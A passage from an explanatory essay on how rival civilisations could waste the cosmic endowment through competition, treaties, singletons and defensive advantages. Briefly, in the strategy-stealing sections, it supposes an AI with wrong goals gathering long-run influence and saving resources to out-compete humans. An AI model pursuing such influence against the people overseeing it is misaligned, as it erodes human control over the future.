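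Pooling would therefore matter most to civilisations that couldn't wait. But those that couldn't wait because they distrusted their neighbours would be the least likely to put their matter into a hole that a neighbour might control.

### Is early use worse than the race itself?

Sandberg, who expects fast probes to use up very little of the universe, warns that using resources too early could lose a factor of 10^30. He takes that factor from the aestivation paper, so the objections to it apply here too. These are the losses in the examples, assuming that value is proportional to whatever each example measures:

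| What happens | Share of the attainable value lost |
|---|---|
| A civilisation sends probes everywhere at a Lorentz factor of 100 million | About 0.0005% |
| Two rivals burn part of one galaxy on ships to win another | 25% |
| Two rivals grab a stock that would have grown by half | 33% |
| Two equal rivals make separate black holes | 50% |
| A hundred equal rivals make separate black holes | 99% |
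| Rivals dump heat at 3 kelvins when they could have waited for 10^−8 | All but one part in 300 million |

This comparison changes little whether the gain from waiting is 10^30 or only a thousandfold, because giving up a thousandfold gain already loses 99.9% of what waiting would have yielded. It depends more on whether there is a large gain at all and how likely rivals are to give it up. Even with only a 1% chance that they would lose nearly everything this way, the expected loss would be about 2,000 times the loss from the fuel used.

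This matters much less if value has an upper limit, or if owners can defend what they have. Anyone who drops out of a race for territory while others continue loses territory, but an owner with a secure store can use it as slowly as it likes, even if all its neighbours are using theirs up quickly.

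## Is loss through competition different from loss through selfish values?

An owner who is safe from rivals can still use resources badly. A ruler might control a thousand galaxies in peace and fill them with monuments to himself. Competition didn't cause this loss, so a treaty wouldn't prevent it. But if two rulers destroyed a thousand galaxies fighting over who got to build the monuments, a treaty would prevent that destruction, even if the galaxies were still used for monuments.

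One way to test whether competition caused a loss is to ask whether the loss would disappear if all the parties could make binding agreements at no cost. If it would, competition caused it. If not, it comes from what the parties want. The answer matters in practice because treaties can't fix bad values, and even parties with good values may still end up in a race.

### Selfish and altruistic rivals

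In the earlier galaxy game, two groups each own half of one galaxy, and each burns half of what it owns to win a share of a second. Together they lose 25% of the two galaxies. With a binding agreement, they would burn nothing and split the second galaxy equally.

Suppose two groups of altruists have linear values, meaning that twice the resources are always worth twice as much to them. One wants to create as much pleasure as possible, the other wants to create as much freedom as possible, and each thinks the other's project is worthless. They would race for resources as hard as two selfish groups that each wanted as much as possible for themselves. Now suppose instead that both groups are selfish, but each wants only a comfortable life in one solar system. They already own more than they need, so they would use up no resources competing and would leave almost everything unused.

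Here is how good each future is, as a share of the best possible, according to somebody who cares only about pleasure:

| Parties | Without agreements | With agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish and easily satisfied | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| Altruistic, with rival linear values | 37.5% | 50% |

The selfish groups lose almost everything because of their values and nothing because of competition. The altruists lose 50 percentage points because half of the resources would go to freedom even if they never raced. They lose another 12.5 points by racing, which is only half of the 25% they use up, because the other half would have gone to freedom, which this observer considers worthless.

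Selfish people can also have linear values. Forethought's examples are people who want thousands of blissful copies of themselves, galaxies as collector's items, or ever more shrines to their own image. They would race as hard as the altruists in the table. But altruists who agreed completely about what was good would have no reason to race each other, since they wouldn't mind who won.

How hard the groups race therefore depends on what each thinks of the other's plans. If each thinks a unit of resources in its rival's hands is worth a fraction α of a unit in its own, each burns (1 − α)/4 of a galaxy in the game:

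| What each group thinks of its rival's plans | α | Share of the two galaxies burned |
|---|---|---|
| As good as its own | 1 | 0% |
| Half as good | 0.5 | 12.5% |
| Worthless | 0 | 25% |
| As bad as its own are good | −1 | 50% |

In the last row, each group burns everything it owns at the start. Altruists may be more likely than selfish people to end up there, because they may be horrified by what people with different values will do with a galaxy. Selfish people usually don't care what happens in a galaxy they can't have.

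### Two pictures of a good future

In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes two reasons for optimism. One is that people who want the best for themselves will bargain and create a world that is good to live in. The other is that some people will have altruistic values and use their influence to make the world better.

Self-interested bargaining has worked well for material wealth. Forethought points out that very few people in history have tried to make the whole world rich, but trade has made it vastly richer anyway. On this view, the main danger is that bargaining breaks down, as it does in wasteful competition.

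Even perfect bargaining might leave out most of what is valuable, though. Christiano argues that selfish people have little reason to create as many new people as they could, or to make sure those people enjoy their lives. Selfish people might use most of their resources to run machines that feel nothing. Forethought adds that they might create digital servants with bad lives, if the servants were useful. The servants couldn't take part in the bargaining because they wouldn't exist yet.

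Christiano suspects that altruists would therefore produce most of the value in the future even if they controlled only 1% of the resources. Suppose they get the full value from each unit of resources, while everyone else gets 0.5% of it. The altruists would then produce two thirds of all the value, but the whole future would be worth only 1.5% as much as the best possible future, even though nobody had wasted anything on competition.

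People might still become more generous once their own wants are met, but Forethought finds little sign of this among today's billionaires. They own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. This is weak evidence about people billions of times richer, but new technology could also give them new ways to spend money on themselves.

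### Does competition favour selfish people?

Christiano thinks that long competition favours patience, whereas many people expect it to eliminate kindness. Patient investors save more and end up with more of the wealth. People who care about the distant future may have more children to influence it, or use their political power to shape institutions rather than to win today's disputes.

Suppose everyone earns 5% a year on their wealth. Patient people spend 1% of their wealth each year, so it grows by 4%, while impatient people spend 4%, so theirs grows by 1%. If patient people start with 1% of all wealth, they will have half of it after about 157 years and more than 99% after 400.

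Animals and companies don't seem to fit this theory, and Christiano gives two reasons. Animals can't plan for the distant future, so they evolved direct urges to eat, fight and reproduce. People can plan, but they can't reliably pass on their values. Their children form their own, and a charity that hires new staff gradually takes on the values of the people it hires. Digital minds that could plan far ahead and copy their values exactly would have neither limitation. Selection would then not favor selfish goals, since gathering resources is useful for almost any long-term goal.

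Christiano also thinks that when people consider the distant future, they mostly want things that he would like too. He guesses that a mixture of everyone's long-term wishes would be perhaps ten times worse than his own ideal, but probably not a thousand times worse.

If he is right, the future may be much more altruistic than the present, but not necessarily less wasteful. Christiano says that if he wanted to fill the universe with happy people and a rival wanted to fill it with copies of himself, he would gather resources too, or work with others to stop the rival's expansion, rather than start by making people happy while the rival took everything. Patient altruists with different ideals could end up competing for resources like anyone else.

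Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, challenges the argument in a paper for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that researches how to prevent suffering on a vast scale. He mainly objects that fanatics can be patient too. In one example, patient altruists start as 1% of the population and fanatics as 0.2%, while everyone else is short-sighted. The altruists' ideas spread at a rate of 1.5, the fanatics' at 1.8 and everyone else's at 1. The altruists grow to just over 20% of the population, then shrink as the fanatics take over.

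Crawford argues that even a small average difference in how fast ideas spread can eventually decide the outcome, and that nobody can predict this difference over centuries. He doesn't think fanatics will always spread their ideas faster. Careful, impartial ethics may appeal to more people in peaceful and prosperous times, while fanatical movements have often grown quickly in times of fear.

He also argues that altruists may be too cautious to win. They worry more about accidents, unintended consequences and being wrong about ethics, so they may hesitate to do anything drastic. Someone who cares only about the next few years has fewer reasons to hesitate and may still change the distant future unintentionally, for example by reshaping institutions for personal gain.

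Selection also takes time. In the savings example, patient people would have only about 4% of the wealth after 50 years. If people made the most important decisions by then and couldn't reverse them, patience would have had little effect. Forethought makes this point too, and adds that patient people might be selfish or mistaken about what is good.

In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai raised the further problem that a mind that reliably kept its values might be less efficient than one that didn't, and so might lose to it. Christiano replied that a rival unable to reason about the future would be weak in the long run, unless it won some irreversible victory first. But he accepted that values could change a lot during the transition to machine intelligence. He put the probability that people would handle this well above 50% but below 90%.

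### Why trade helps least when values are linear

If altruists remain a minority, they might still get much of what they want through trade. Suppose most people want a comfortable human civilisation in the Milky Way, and a few want as much happiness as possible anywhere. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Philosophers call this a moral trade, because at least one party makes it for moral reasons.

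That trade works because the majority is easily satisfied. Groups could also trade if they cared about different places or times, or if one was more willing to accept a risky share. For example, a group that wanted to help people alive now could sell its claim to distant galaxies.

Trade is much less useful between groups that both have linear values and care equally about every place and time. If they split the resources equally and don't trade, each gets half the value of its ideal future. To do better, they need a use for the resources that both like. Suppose one group wants bliss and the other wants wisdom. They could use all the resources to create people who are both blissful and wise. If each group thinks this is 60% as good as its favourite use, each gets 60% of its ideal instead of 50%. If each thinks it is only 40% as good, each does better by using its own half as it prefers.

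Even a perfect compromise between two equal groups could only double what each gets. A hundred equal groups could in principle each gain a hundredfold, but only by using resources in a way that was almost ideal by all their different standards. Forethought thinks such a use rarely exists.

Groups with similar values may have less to trade than groups with different ones. If two religions both care about worship but serve different gods, neither gains from a temple to the other's god. Either might do better by trading with environmentalists.

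Since linear groups can gain so little from trade, how much each owns before trading starts matters a great deal. Forethought's rough guess is that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with linear values as in the whole population. So if one person in a hundred is altruistic, about one in ten of those with linear values would be, and the other 90% would want something else. The importance of initial holdings also gives everyone a reason to race for resources before they make any agreement.

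Under the binding-agreement test, missed trades also count as losses from competition. If two groups would both prefer a civilisation of blissful, wise people but can't trust each other to build it, a binding agreement would remove the loss, even though neither group has spent anything on beating the other. To find the part that competition causes, one can imagine a narrower agreement in which the parties promise only to stop spending resources against each other. In the galaxy game, that agreement would save the fuel, and any further gain would come from trade.

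### When everyone cares a little but nobody pays

Some goods are worth paying for only if many people pay together. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) studies goods that many people want to exist for moral reasons, even if they never benefit personally. One example might be an end to factory farming.

Suppose a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with flourishing civilisations, which everyone values a little. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations as much as a thousand galaxies of flourishing civilisations. If they decide separately, they all choose simulations. But if they all agreed to switch, each would give up one galaxy of simulations and get a million galaxies of flourishing civilisations, which they value a thousand times as much.

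Forethought also gives an example in which 10 billion people share $100 trillion equally and also want some ordinary comforts. If they can't coordinate, they spend $4 trillion on comforts, $96 trillion on private projects and nothing on the shared good. If they can, they spend $1 trillion on comforts and $99 trillion on the shared good. A dictator with the same tastes would spend $400 on comforts and the rest on private projects, because the shared good is worth funding only if at least 5 billion people pay for it together and the dictator has nobody to share the cost with.

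In this kind of world, it may hardly matter how selfish people are, as long as they all care a little about the same thing. An agreement could fix the problem without changing anyone's values, even though someone who saw only the galaxies of simulations would probably blame selfishness.

The result depends on how people respond to prices. Many people today seem to give away a fixed share of their income, however much good each dollar does. If that continued, they wouldn't spend more on the shared good even if an agreement made it a million times cheaper for each of them. People might also agree on something worthless or harmful, such as punishing wrongdoers excessively.

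Free-riding isn't wasteful competition either, because the owners of the simulations aren't trying to beat one another. It is also hard to prevent with contracts. Each of the million owners would most like to keep their own simulations while everyone else switches. A contract that took effect only if everyone signed would remove that option, but one refusal would stop it from taking effect. If each person independently had a 99.999% chance of signing, the chance that all million signed would be about one in 22,000.

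A contract that needed only 90% of the signatures could still take effect if some people refused. But each person would then expect their own signature to make almost no difference, so they would have little reason to sign. Forethought finds that such contracts usually fail in groups of thousands to tens of millions unless the gains are extremely large. People with advanced technology might also alter their own minds to stop caring about the good, so that nobody would ask them to contribute to it.

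So "binding agreements at no cost" has to mean a single agreement that covers everyone and that nobody can stay out of while enjoying the benefits. It isn't enough for courts to enforce every contract people choose to sign. The test can show that a better outcome was available to all, but not that the parties would have reached it.

### Competition can change what people want

The test assumes that the parties' values stay the same, but competition may change them or replace the people who hold them. This can lead to what the political scientist Allan Dafoe calls "value erosion". Bostrom describes two ways it could happen.

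In his first scenario, people make digital copies of human minds, called uploads. Uploads find that they can save effort by buying mental skills from specialists. They rent modules to do arithmetic or put their thoughts into words, and eventually to make their personal decisions. Those who insist on thinking for themselves, like people who knit their own cardigans, may enjoy it, but they produce less, and more efficient rivals gradually replace them. The economy could end up full of structures far more intelligent than any person, with no conscious being left to benefit from them.

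In the other scenario, workers stay conscious but have no time for anything except work. People enjoy jokes, love, games and art partly because the tendencies behind them helped their ancestors survive. If those tendencies stopped being useful, minds that did dull, repetitive work without a break might outcompete the others.

Bostrom thinks the present is a poor guide to whether this could happen, because people today don't reproduce nearly as much as they could. Few men donate as much sperm as possible, and couples in rich countries often have far fewer children than they could support. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly. If their number doubled every week while the economy doubled every year, average income would fall to about 1/900 of its original level in ten weeks. Uploads would soon be unable to afford any spending on pleasure.

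He doesn't predict that either scenario will happen. The most efficient minds might turn out to combine abilities in roughly the way human minds do, because a mathematics module might work well only with a language module fitted to it. Perhaps any mind able to understand itself and its surroundings is conscious, in which case competition couldn't remove consciousness without also removing useful intelligence. Nobody knows enough about consciousness to say whether this is true. There is less reason to expect joy, leisure or concern for the weak to always be useful.

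People who value things such as enjoyment could lose out to competition in two ways. They might lose their resources and die out, or they might keep what they own but become a shrinking minority as others claim the rest of the universe. Bostrom regards both outcomes as disasters. If people who enjoyed life kept the Milky Way forever and unfeeling machines took the other 20 billion galaxies, enjoyment would survive, but almost all of the opportunity for it would be lost.

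Protection for a happy minority is also a moral public good. Bostrom imagines a million people who all want beings that enjoy life to exist in the distant future. Each knows that their contribution will make almost no difference, so each spends the money on something else, and such beings disappear. All of these people would have preferred that everyone put part of their resources into a fund to protect such beings.

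The result of the binding-agreement test can change over time in these scenarios. At the start, most uploads would prefer that everyone keep their hobbies, and they give up their own only because their rivals do. An agreement could save the hobbies, so the loss comes from competition. A thousand generations later, the remaining minds may want nothing except work and would refuse the same agreement, so the loss would seem to come from their values. Finding the original cause requires applying the test while some parties still want something better.

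Even at the start, some people might refuse. Bostrom assumes that some people alive today would happily give up leisure and make many copies of themselves if they could. If enough early uploads felt that way, their values would partly cause the loss from the beginning.

### Can good values keep up?

People with good values might avoid this fate by copying their rivals, as the Eudaimonians did when they raced the Locusts. This idea is known as the strategy-stealing assumption, which Christiano originally stated about AI. He assumed that if an AI with the wrong goals could do something to gain long-run influence, a similarly sized group of humans could do something equivalent and gain about as much.

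The name comes from a proof about games in which an extra move never hurts. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any move and then follow the same strategy. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have such a strategy.

If the assumption holds, a group that starts with 30% of the resources can expect to keep about 30% of the influence, whatever its rivals do. This influence is *flexible*, meaning the group can use it for any purpose once the competition is over. But the assumption doesn't limit how much the competition will waste. If two groups match each other's arms spending, for example, each keeps its share of the total, but the total shrinks.

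There are several reasons why copying might fail:

- Some groups refuse to lie, torture or break promises, even when their rivals gain by doing so.
- A group that wants to protect biological humans has to defend fragile bodies that its rivals can ignore.
- Goals that are easy to measure, such as profit, may be easier to give to an AI than goals such as wisdom.
- A group that stops to check whether its plans cause suffering may lose to one that never asks.

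People might also fail to copy a good strategy because they don't care enough about the long run. Suppose humans and an AI each own half of everything. The AI saves all of its half for the distant future, while the humans save a tenth of theirs and spend the rest now. The humans will then have about 9% of the long-run influence. Christiano describes this as a one-time loss that wouldn't change the basic competition. Wei Dai replied in the comments that humanity could still lose much of the universe's potential value this way, if people would have cared more about the future after thinking it over. He added that people may be unable to understand a complicated strategy well enough to copy it.

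The Locusts are a harder case because they like the race itself. Two groups that race only to win galaxies could negotiate, since both would want to save fuel. Locusts would refuse any deal that slowed them down. If the Eudaimonians have to burn nine tenths of their half of the galaxies to keep up, as in the earlier example, they keep only 5% of the total.

All of the other 95% counts as a loss from values under the test, because no agreement that the Locusts would accept could save it. But 45 of those 95 percentage points are fuel that the Eudaimonians burned only because they had rivals. Competition and values together cause that part of the loss. The test is still useful, because it shows that better treaties wouldn't help and that the Eudaimonians would have to stop Locusts from becoming powerful.

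### Rivals who are willing to risk ruin

Wei Dai's main objection to strategy-stealing is that it works only if one side's gain is always the other's loss. If both sides can lose, the side more willing to risk ruin has an advantage that a cautious rival can't copy.

He illustrates this with a game in which at most one of two players can win. If both lose, each gets 0. A gets 3 from winning and 2 if B wins, because A thinks B's future would be fairly good. B gets 3 from winning and 0 if A wins, so B sees A winning as no better than both losing.

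Player A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives A a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both players. If A passes, player B gets the same choices, and the button now gives B the 60% chance of winning. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

If B gets a turn, pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B, compared with 1.5 for passing, so B will press. Knowing this, A compares three options:

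| A's choice | What happens | Value to A |
|---|---|---|
| Press | 60% chance that A wins, 40% chance of ruin | 1.8 |
| Pass | B presses, with a 60% chance that B wins | 1.2 |
| Surrender | B wins for certain | 2 |

A surrenders, and B gets everything without taking any risk. A had the same button and moved first, but pressing it would have been worse for A than giving up. If A had valued B's future at only 1.5, A would have pressed the button. A therefore lost because it was tolerant of B's future and concerned about ruin.

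There is no loss here by the binding-agreement test, because no other outcome would be better for both players. Competition leaves the resources intact but gives them to the player who cares less about ruin. If A had the better values, the future is worse than it could have been.

It is unclear how often real rivals would be in this position. A cautious group might defend itself well enough that its rival's threats didn't matter, or the rival might be less reckless than it seemed. If most parties cared about the long run and few were willing to destroy everything, strategy-stealing could still be roughly right.

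A could also do better by binding itself, before the game starts, to press the button unless B promises to pass. B then has an even chance of winning, worth 1.5, if it promises, and faces certain defeat or ruin, worth 0, if it refuses. B should therefore promise, which raises A's expected payoff from 2 to 2.5. But B could have bound itself first never to make such a promise. If each side commits before learning of the other's commitment, A will press the button, and there is a 40% chance that both lose everything.

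## What could stop wasteful competition, and at what cost?

Farming replaced hunting and gathering almost everywhere, even though early farmers were worse fed and had more disease. Farmers got more food from the same land, so they outnumbered hunter-gatherers and tended to win fights over territory. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, points out that nobody chose this for humanity or could have, because Stone Age people had no way to coordinate across the world. He uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen.

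Assadi describes three conditions that could prevent such a future. A world government could ban practices that give one group an advantage at everyone's expense. Without such a government, rivals could agree to avoid those practices. Or defence could be so much easier than attack that each group could live as it liked and ignore the others. These conditions could also reduce wasteful competition, though each has weaknesses.

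### Bostrom's case for a single authority

Bostrom argues that only a singleton could control evolution in the long run. A singleton is a world order in which one decision-making power at the highest level can prevent challenges to itself. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a moral code that everybody enforced.

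His argument starts from value erosion, as in the earlier scenario where minds that only work replace those that enjoy life. A society could try to keep work-only minds from appearing, but they could develop unexpectedly as existing minds learned new things or gained new abilities. Preventing this completely might require banning all experiments and stopping society from changing.

Bostrom would rather change which minds do well. Suppose a mind that only works earns 110, a mind with hobbies earns 100, and there are equal numbers of each. A tax of 5 on each mind that only works could pay for a subsidy of 5 to each mind with hobbies, leaving both kinds with 105, so minds with hobbies would no longer be at a disadvantage.

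But a country that did this alone would become poorer relative to its rivals. Suppose it grows by 2% a year because of the policy, while an otherwise identical rival grows by 3%. Its share of their combined wealth would fall from 50% to 1% in about 470 years. If it foresaw this, it might drop the policy long before then. A singleton could keep the policy because it would have no outside rivals, at least until it met aliens.

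Bostrom's argument is weaker if growth eventually stops. Once rivals have claimed all the territory and invented everything useful, a country that spends more on enjoyment may no longer fall behind, as long as it can defend itself.

It is hard to say how likely a singleton is. According to Reducing Suffering's *The Future of Darwinism*, Bostrom thinks Earth-based life will probably form one eventually. He notes that people have formed larger and larger groups over history. Assadi accepts that trend but adds that no state has ever ruled the whole world. Existing global institutions also have little power to coerce anyone. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it finds are trying to build nuclear weapons.

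One country could also conquer the rest. Britain went from about 1% of world output to about 15% because the industrial revolution began there. A similar jump today could take a country from 15% to 95%. Even that might not be enough, since countries with small economies can have powerful weapons. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more influence than its economy alone would.

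### How much risk of tyranny is worth taking?

A bad world government could be much harder to escape than a bad national one. Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a global totalitarian state could be unusually stable. Its people would have no freer country to compare it with, and its leaders could let the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. Even a well-meaning government might get worse over time. Hanson suggests that organisations tend to decline with age, much as living things do, and that a world government would have no competitors to keep it working well.

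Suppose a single authority would end all wasteful competition but might become a tyranny that made the future worthless. All else being equal, it would be worth creating only if the chance of tyranny was lower than the share of the future's value that competition would otherwise waste. A 4% chance of tyranny would be too high if competition would waste 3% of that value, but even a 40% chance would be acceptable if it would waste half. If the tyranny would be as bad as a future without waste would be good, the highest acceptable chance would be half as large.

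The calculation leaves out wars and reckless races, which a single authority might also prevent. It also leaves out the struggle over who would be in charge, which could be extremely wasteful because the winner would get everything.

Assadi warns that a world government that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a tiny part of the future. But an authority might not have to last forever. If most of the waste would come from the race to claim territory, a government that lasted long enough to divide up space peacefully could prevent much of it.

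### Can rivals restrain one another without a government?

In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, found a way to stop overfishing. They limited the number of licences and divided the fishing area into numbered spots. Each fisher drew lots for a starting spot and moved to the next one every day, so everybody got a turn at the best places. The fishers enforced the rules themselves. Assadi uses this case, from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's work, to show that people can sometimes manage a shared resource without a government or private ownership. Countries have done something similar by limiting CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

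The fishers had several advantages that rival civilisations might lack. They could easily see a boat in the wrong place, and they would be back the next day to deal with it. No fisher could win the whole sea forever by cheating once.

New technology might help rivals overcome some of the secrecy and commitment problems that cause war. Zero-knowledge proofs, for example, prove that a claim is true without revealing anything else. A state might use something like them to prove that it could retaliate against a nuclear attack without revealing where its missiles were. Reliable lie detectors could let leaders show that they weren't bluffing. But Assadi cautions that technology might also make people better at deceiving one another.

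States could make their promises more credible by handing over a deposit that they would lose if they were caught cheating. If a state would gain 30 by breaking a treaty and had a 50% chance of getting caught, a deposit of more than 60 would remove the temptation. Jon Hovi and colleagues have proposed such deposits for climate treaties. Deposits would work less well when a single act of cheating could win everything, because the winner could then take its deposit back.

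Rivals might also build a machine together to enforce their agreements. But each side would have to make sure the other hadn't sabotaged it, which could be very difficult. In a 2015 programming contest, participants wrote software for an imaginary nuclear disarmament inspection. The code had to look harmless to experts but secretly accept fake warheads as real. The winning entry let an object with only a tiny amount of nuclear material pass as a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

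Some people expect advanced AI systems to cooperate almost perfectly by showing one another their code. Assadi doubts this because systems like today's may understand their own workings no better than people understand their brains.

Agreement would be easier if everybody wanted the same things. Assadi considers whether people's values might converge as they learn more, or whether rich people might see less reason to fight over wealth. But Forethought cautions against inferring too much from today's agreement. People with very different values all want health, wealth and freedom, partly because these are useful for almost any goal. They might disagree much more about what to do with a galaxy.

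Some parties may not want a compromise. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines someone who thinks a mind with twice the matter is four times as valuable. They would rather take an even chance of winning all matter, which is worth half the maximum value to them, than a guaranteed half of it, which is worth only a quarter. Tomasik thinks such people are rare. The Locusts would also refuse to compromise.

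### Could strong defences replace central rule?

The people of the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, could keep hunting and gathering after farming had taken over on the continents, because farmers couldn't reach them. Assadi suggests this as an example of a strong defensive advantage. The islanders didn't need to make a treaty with the farmers or obey the same government. But their protection depended on the limits of other people's technology, and it eventually ended as ships improved.

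Space might protect its inhabitants more reliably. In an extract in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), Beren Millidge argues that invaders are at a disadvantage because they have to carry fuel to slow down when they arrive. As in the earlier calculations, that fuel makes a fast ship many times heavier than its payload.

Millidge's argument gives more reason to think that conquest is hard than that destruction is, because a projectile built to smash into its target doesn't have to slow down. Even if the difficulty of conquest deterred attackers who want a galaxy's resources, those who fear its inhabitants might still fire at them.

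Even perfect defences wouldn't stop a race for unclaimed territory. They could make it worse, because whoever arrived first could keep it forever. Strong defences would work much better if everyone had already agreed who could settle where.

Some disasters might also get past any defences. JordanStone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, worries about self-replicating machines, strange forms of matter and the collapse of empty space into a more stable state. He argues that with enough independent settlements, somebody would almost certainly cause such a disaster eventually. If a million settlements each had a one in a billion chance per year of destroying the whole galaxy, the galaxy would have a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and almost no chance of lasting ten thousand.

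Nobody knows whether all of these disasters are possible. If they are, each settlement would need protection from its neighbours' mistakes as well as their attacks. That would require common rules, though they might cover only a few dangerous activities and leave everything else to the settlements.

### What is the chance that all three fail?

Assadi combines the three conditions in a formula:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither of the others)

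Suppose each condition has a 30% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones have failed. The chance that none holds is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. Here is the result for other probabilities:

| Chance of each condition, if the earlier ones fail | Minimum chance of an evolutionary future |
|---|---|
| 10% | 73% |
| 30% | 34% |
| 50% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 0.8% |

These figures are only illustrations, and Assadi doesn't defend any particular estimate. He argues that people can dismiss the danger only if they are very confident about at least one condition or fairly confident about all three. The calculation also assumes that humanity survives and keeps control of its AI systems. A 20% chance that it doesn't would lower the 34% to 27%.

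Treating the conditions as independent can make the result too low, because the distrust that prevented a world government might also prevent a treaty. If that distrust reduced the chance of strong coordination from 30% to 15%, the minimum would rise from 34% to 42%.

The formula gives a minimum because a world government, a treaty or strong defences would only make it possible for people to choose their future. A government might use its power badly or fail to foresee the results. If there were a 20% chance of an evolutionary future even when one of these conditions held, the total probability would be 47% instead of 34%.

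But the minimum holds only if an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions fail. If it were only 60% likely in that case, the minimum would fall to 21%. There is some reason to doubt this certainty, because many countries restrict nuclear power more than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer, and those countries haven't disappeared. Assadi replies that the modern world may be unusual, because technology changes too fast for competition to eliminate bad policies and people are rich enough to tolerate some inefficiency. If progress stopped and populations grew until most people were poor again, competition might become much harsher.

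That is a good reply for a contest that lasts millions of years, but less so for a short race. Weaker conditions might also be enough in combination. For example, fairly good defences and a few limited treaties could together protect people from most competitive pressure. Under the formula, such a world would still count as failing all three tests.

The result also doesn't measure how likely rivals are to waste most of the cosmic endowment, because rivals in an evolutionary future could use resources efficiently for purposes that nobody today would choose. Even if the danger is large, people may be unable to reduce it much. Assadi notes that if competition shapes history more than decisions do, decisions to stop competition may not achieve much.

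### Why rules may have to come first

Distant settlements would be extremely slow to negotiate any agreement. Tomasik imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies about 110 million light years across. Representatives sent from the edge by radio as digital copies would take 55 million years to arrive, and the decisions would take another 55 million years to get back. Even within the Milky Way, each round would take about 100,000 years.

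Checking that everyone obeyed would be harder still. The congress could send inspectors, but a galaxy's inhabitants could break the rules, destroy the inspectors and lie about it. By the time anyone found out, the cheats would have had millions of years to prepare.

Tomasik therefore thinks compromise would be easiest before the first ships leave. The groups could each take their own region of space, or they could send out ships that all carried the same mixture of groups, so that every galaxy would have members of each group who could watch one another. Under the second plan, nobody would gain by claiming more than their share of galaxies. But one group might still eliminate the others in its galaxy, and anyone outside it would be too far away to help.

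Bostrom suggests giving every settler a basic desire to obey a few shared laws and to pass that desire on. A singleton could put off settling distant space until it knew how to do this reliably. Tomasik isn't sure anyone will ever know how, because minds that keep learning for billions of years may come to want different things.

The cosmic endowment shrinks so slowly that waiting would lose very little of it, but everybody would have to wait. A group that suspects its rivals of preparing to leave has a reason to leave first, and once a group has left without shared laws, it may soon be too far away to stop.

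Today's rules would not settle much. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming sovereignty over the Moon or any other celestial body, but they disagree about what it allows them to do there. O'Brien, in *Is outer space a de jure common-pool resource?*, argues that the treaty makes space a shared resource. On his reading, even the "safety zones" in the Artemis Accords, a more recent set of proposed rules, would break it. *Influencing United Nations space governance* calls the United Nations' rules on permanent settlements and space resources vague, and finds that national laws and deals between pairs of countries have taken the lead.

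The deep seabed is a more encouraging precedent. Under the Law of the Sea treaty, an international authority signs contracts with those who want to explore the seabed for minerals. In *Beyond UNISPACE*, O'Brien counts 157 countries that have adopted the treaty. The United States isn't one of them, because 34 senators, enough to block it, said in 2012 that they would vote against it. A similar gap in a space agreement could be much more serious, since one powerful country outside it could start the race by itself.

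### Deals made before anyone knows who will win

Two powers may find it easiest to share the future while neither knows which will dominate it. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers a deal the United States and China could make before very rapid progress in AI gives one an unbeatable lead. Suppose each has an even chance of winning, and the winner would get 10,000 units of resources while the loser would keep 1. They could instead agree to take 5,000 each.

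Forethought assumes that each power values resources logarithmically, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The even gamble between 1 and 10,000 is then worth the same as a guaranteed 100 units, while the deal gives each side 5,000.

An equal split becomes harder to agree on as one side pulls ahead. A power with a 90% chance of winning would value the gamble at about 4,000, so it would still accept the 5,000 from an equal split. With a 95% chance, it would value the gamble at about 6,300 and demand a larger share. If it were certain to win, it would have no selfish reason to share anything.

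The deal is much less attractive to parties with linear values. For them, an even chance of 10,000 is worth about 5,000, so a guaranteed 5,000 is no improvement. They would still gain if the deal prevented a wasteful race. If racing would use up half of the prize, the gamble would be worth about 2,500, and sharing would double that. Avoiding this waste would be their only reason to accept, since they place no value on certainty itself. That matters because parties with linear values also have the most reason to race for distant galaxies.

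In early deals, people might give away most of the future before they understand its value. In the 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders became enormously rich. *Carving up the future* makes a similar comparison with the treaty that divided newly discovered lands between Spain and Portugal. Two governments could divide up space just as quickly, knowing as little about what is there.

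Forethought suggests that parties could limit how much of their future resources they commit, perhaps to 10%, or let a trusted AI system cancel a deal that was clearly foolish when they made it. They could also settle who owns what and decide how to use it later. That last option would suit wasteful competition well, because rivals could stop racing without agreeing on what a good future looks like.

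A deal could also have an expiry date. The countries that signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because they didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. But an expiry date gives each side a reason to build up strength before the next negotiation, which could restart the race.

Readers of a forum summary of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (Forethought and finm, 2026) disagreed about what the two powers should agree to. One reader, OscarD, worried that rivals who divided up the universe could still fight, threaten one another or burn the cosmic commons. He preferred that the two countries build a single superintelligent AI that took both sides' values into account. Such an AI might end the competition, but it would also be a singleton, so a mistake in its design could be permanent.

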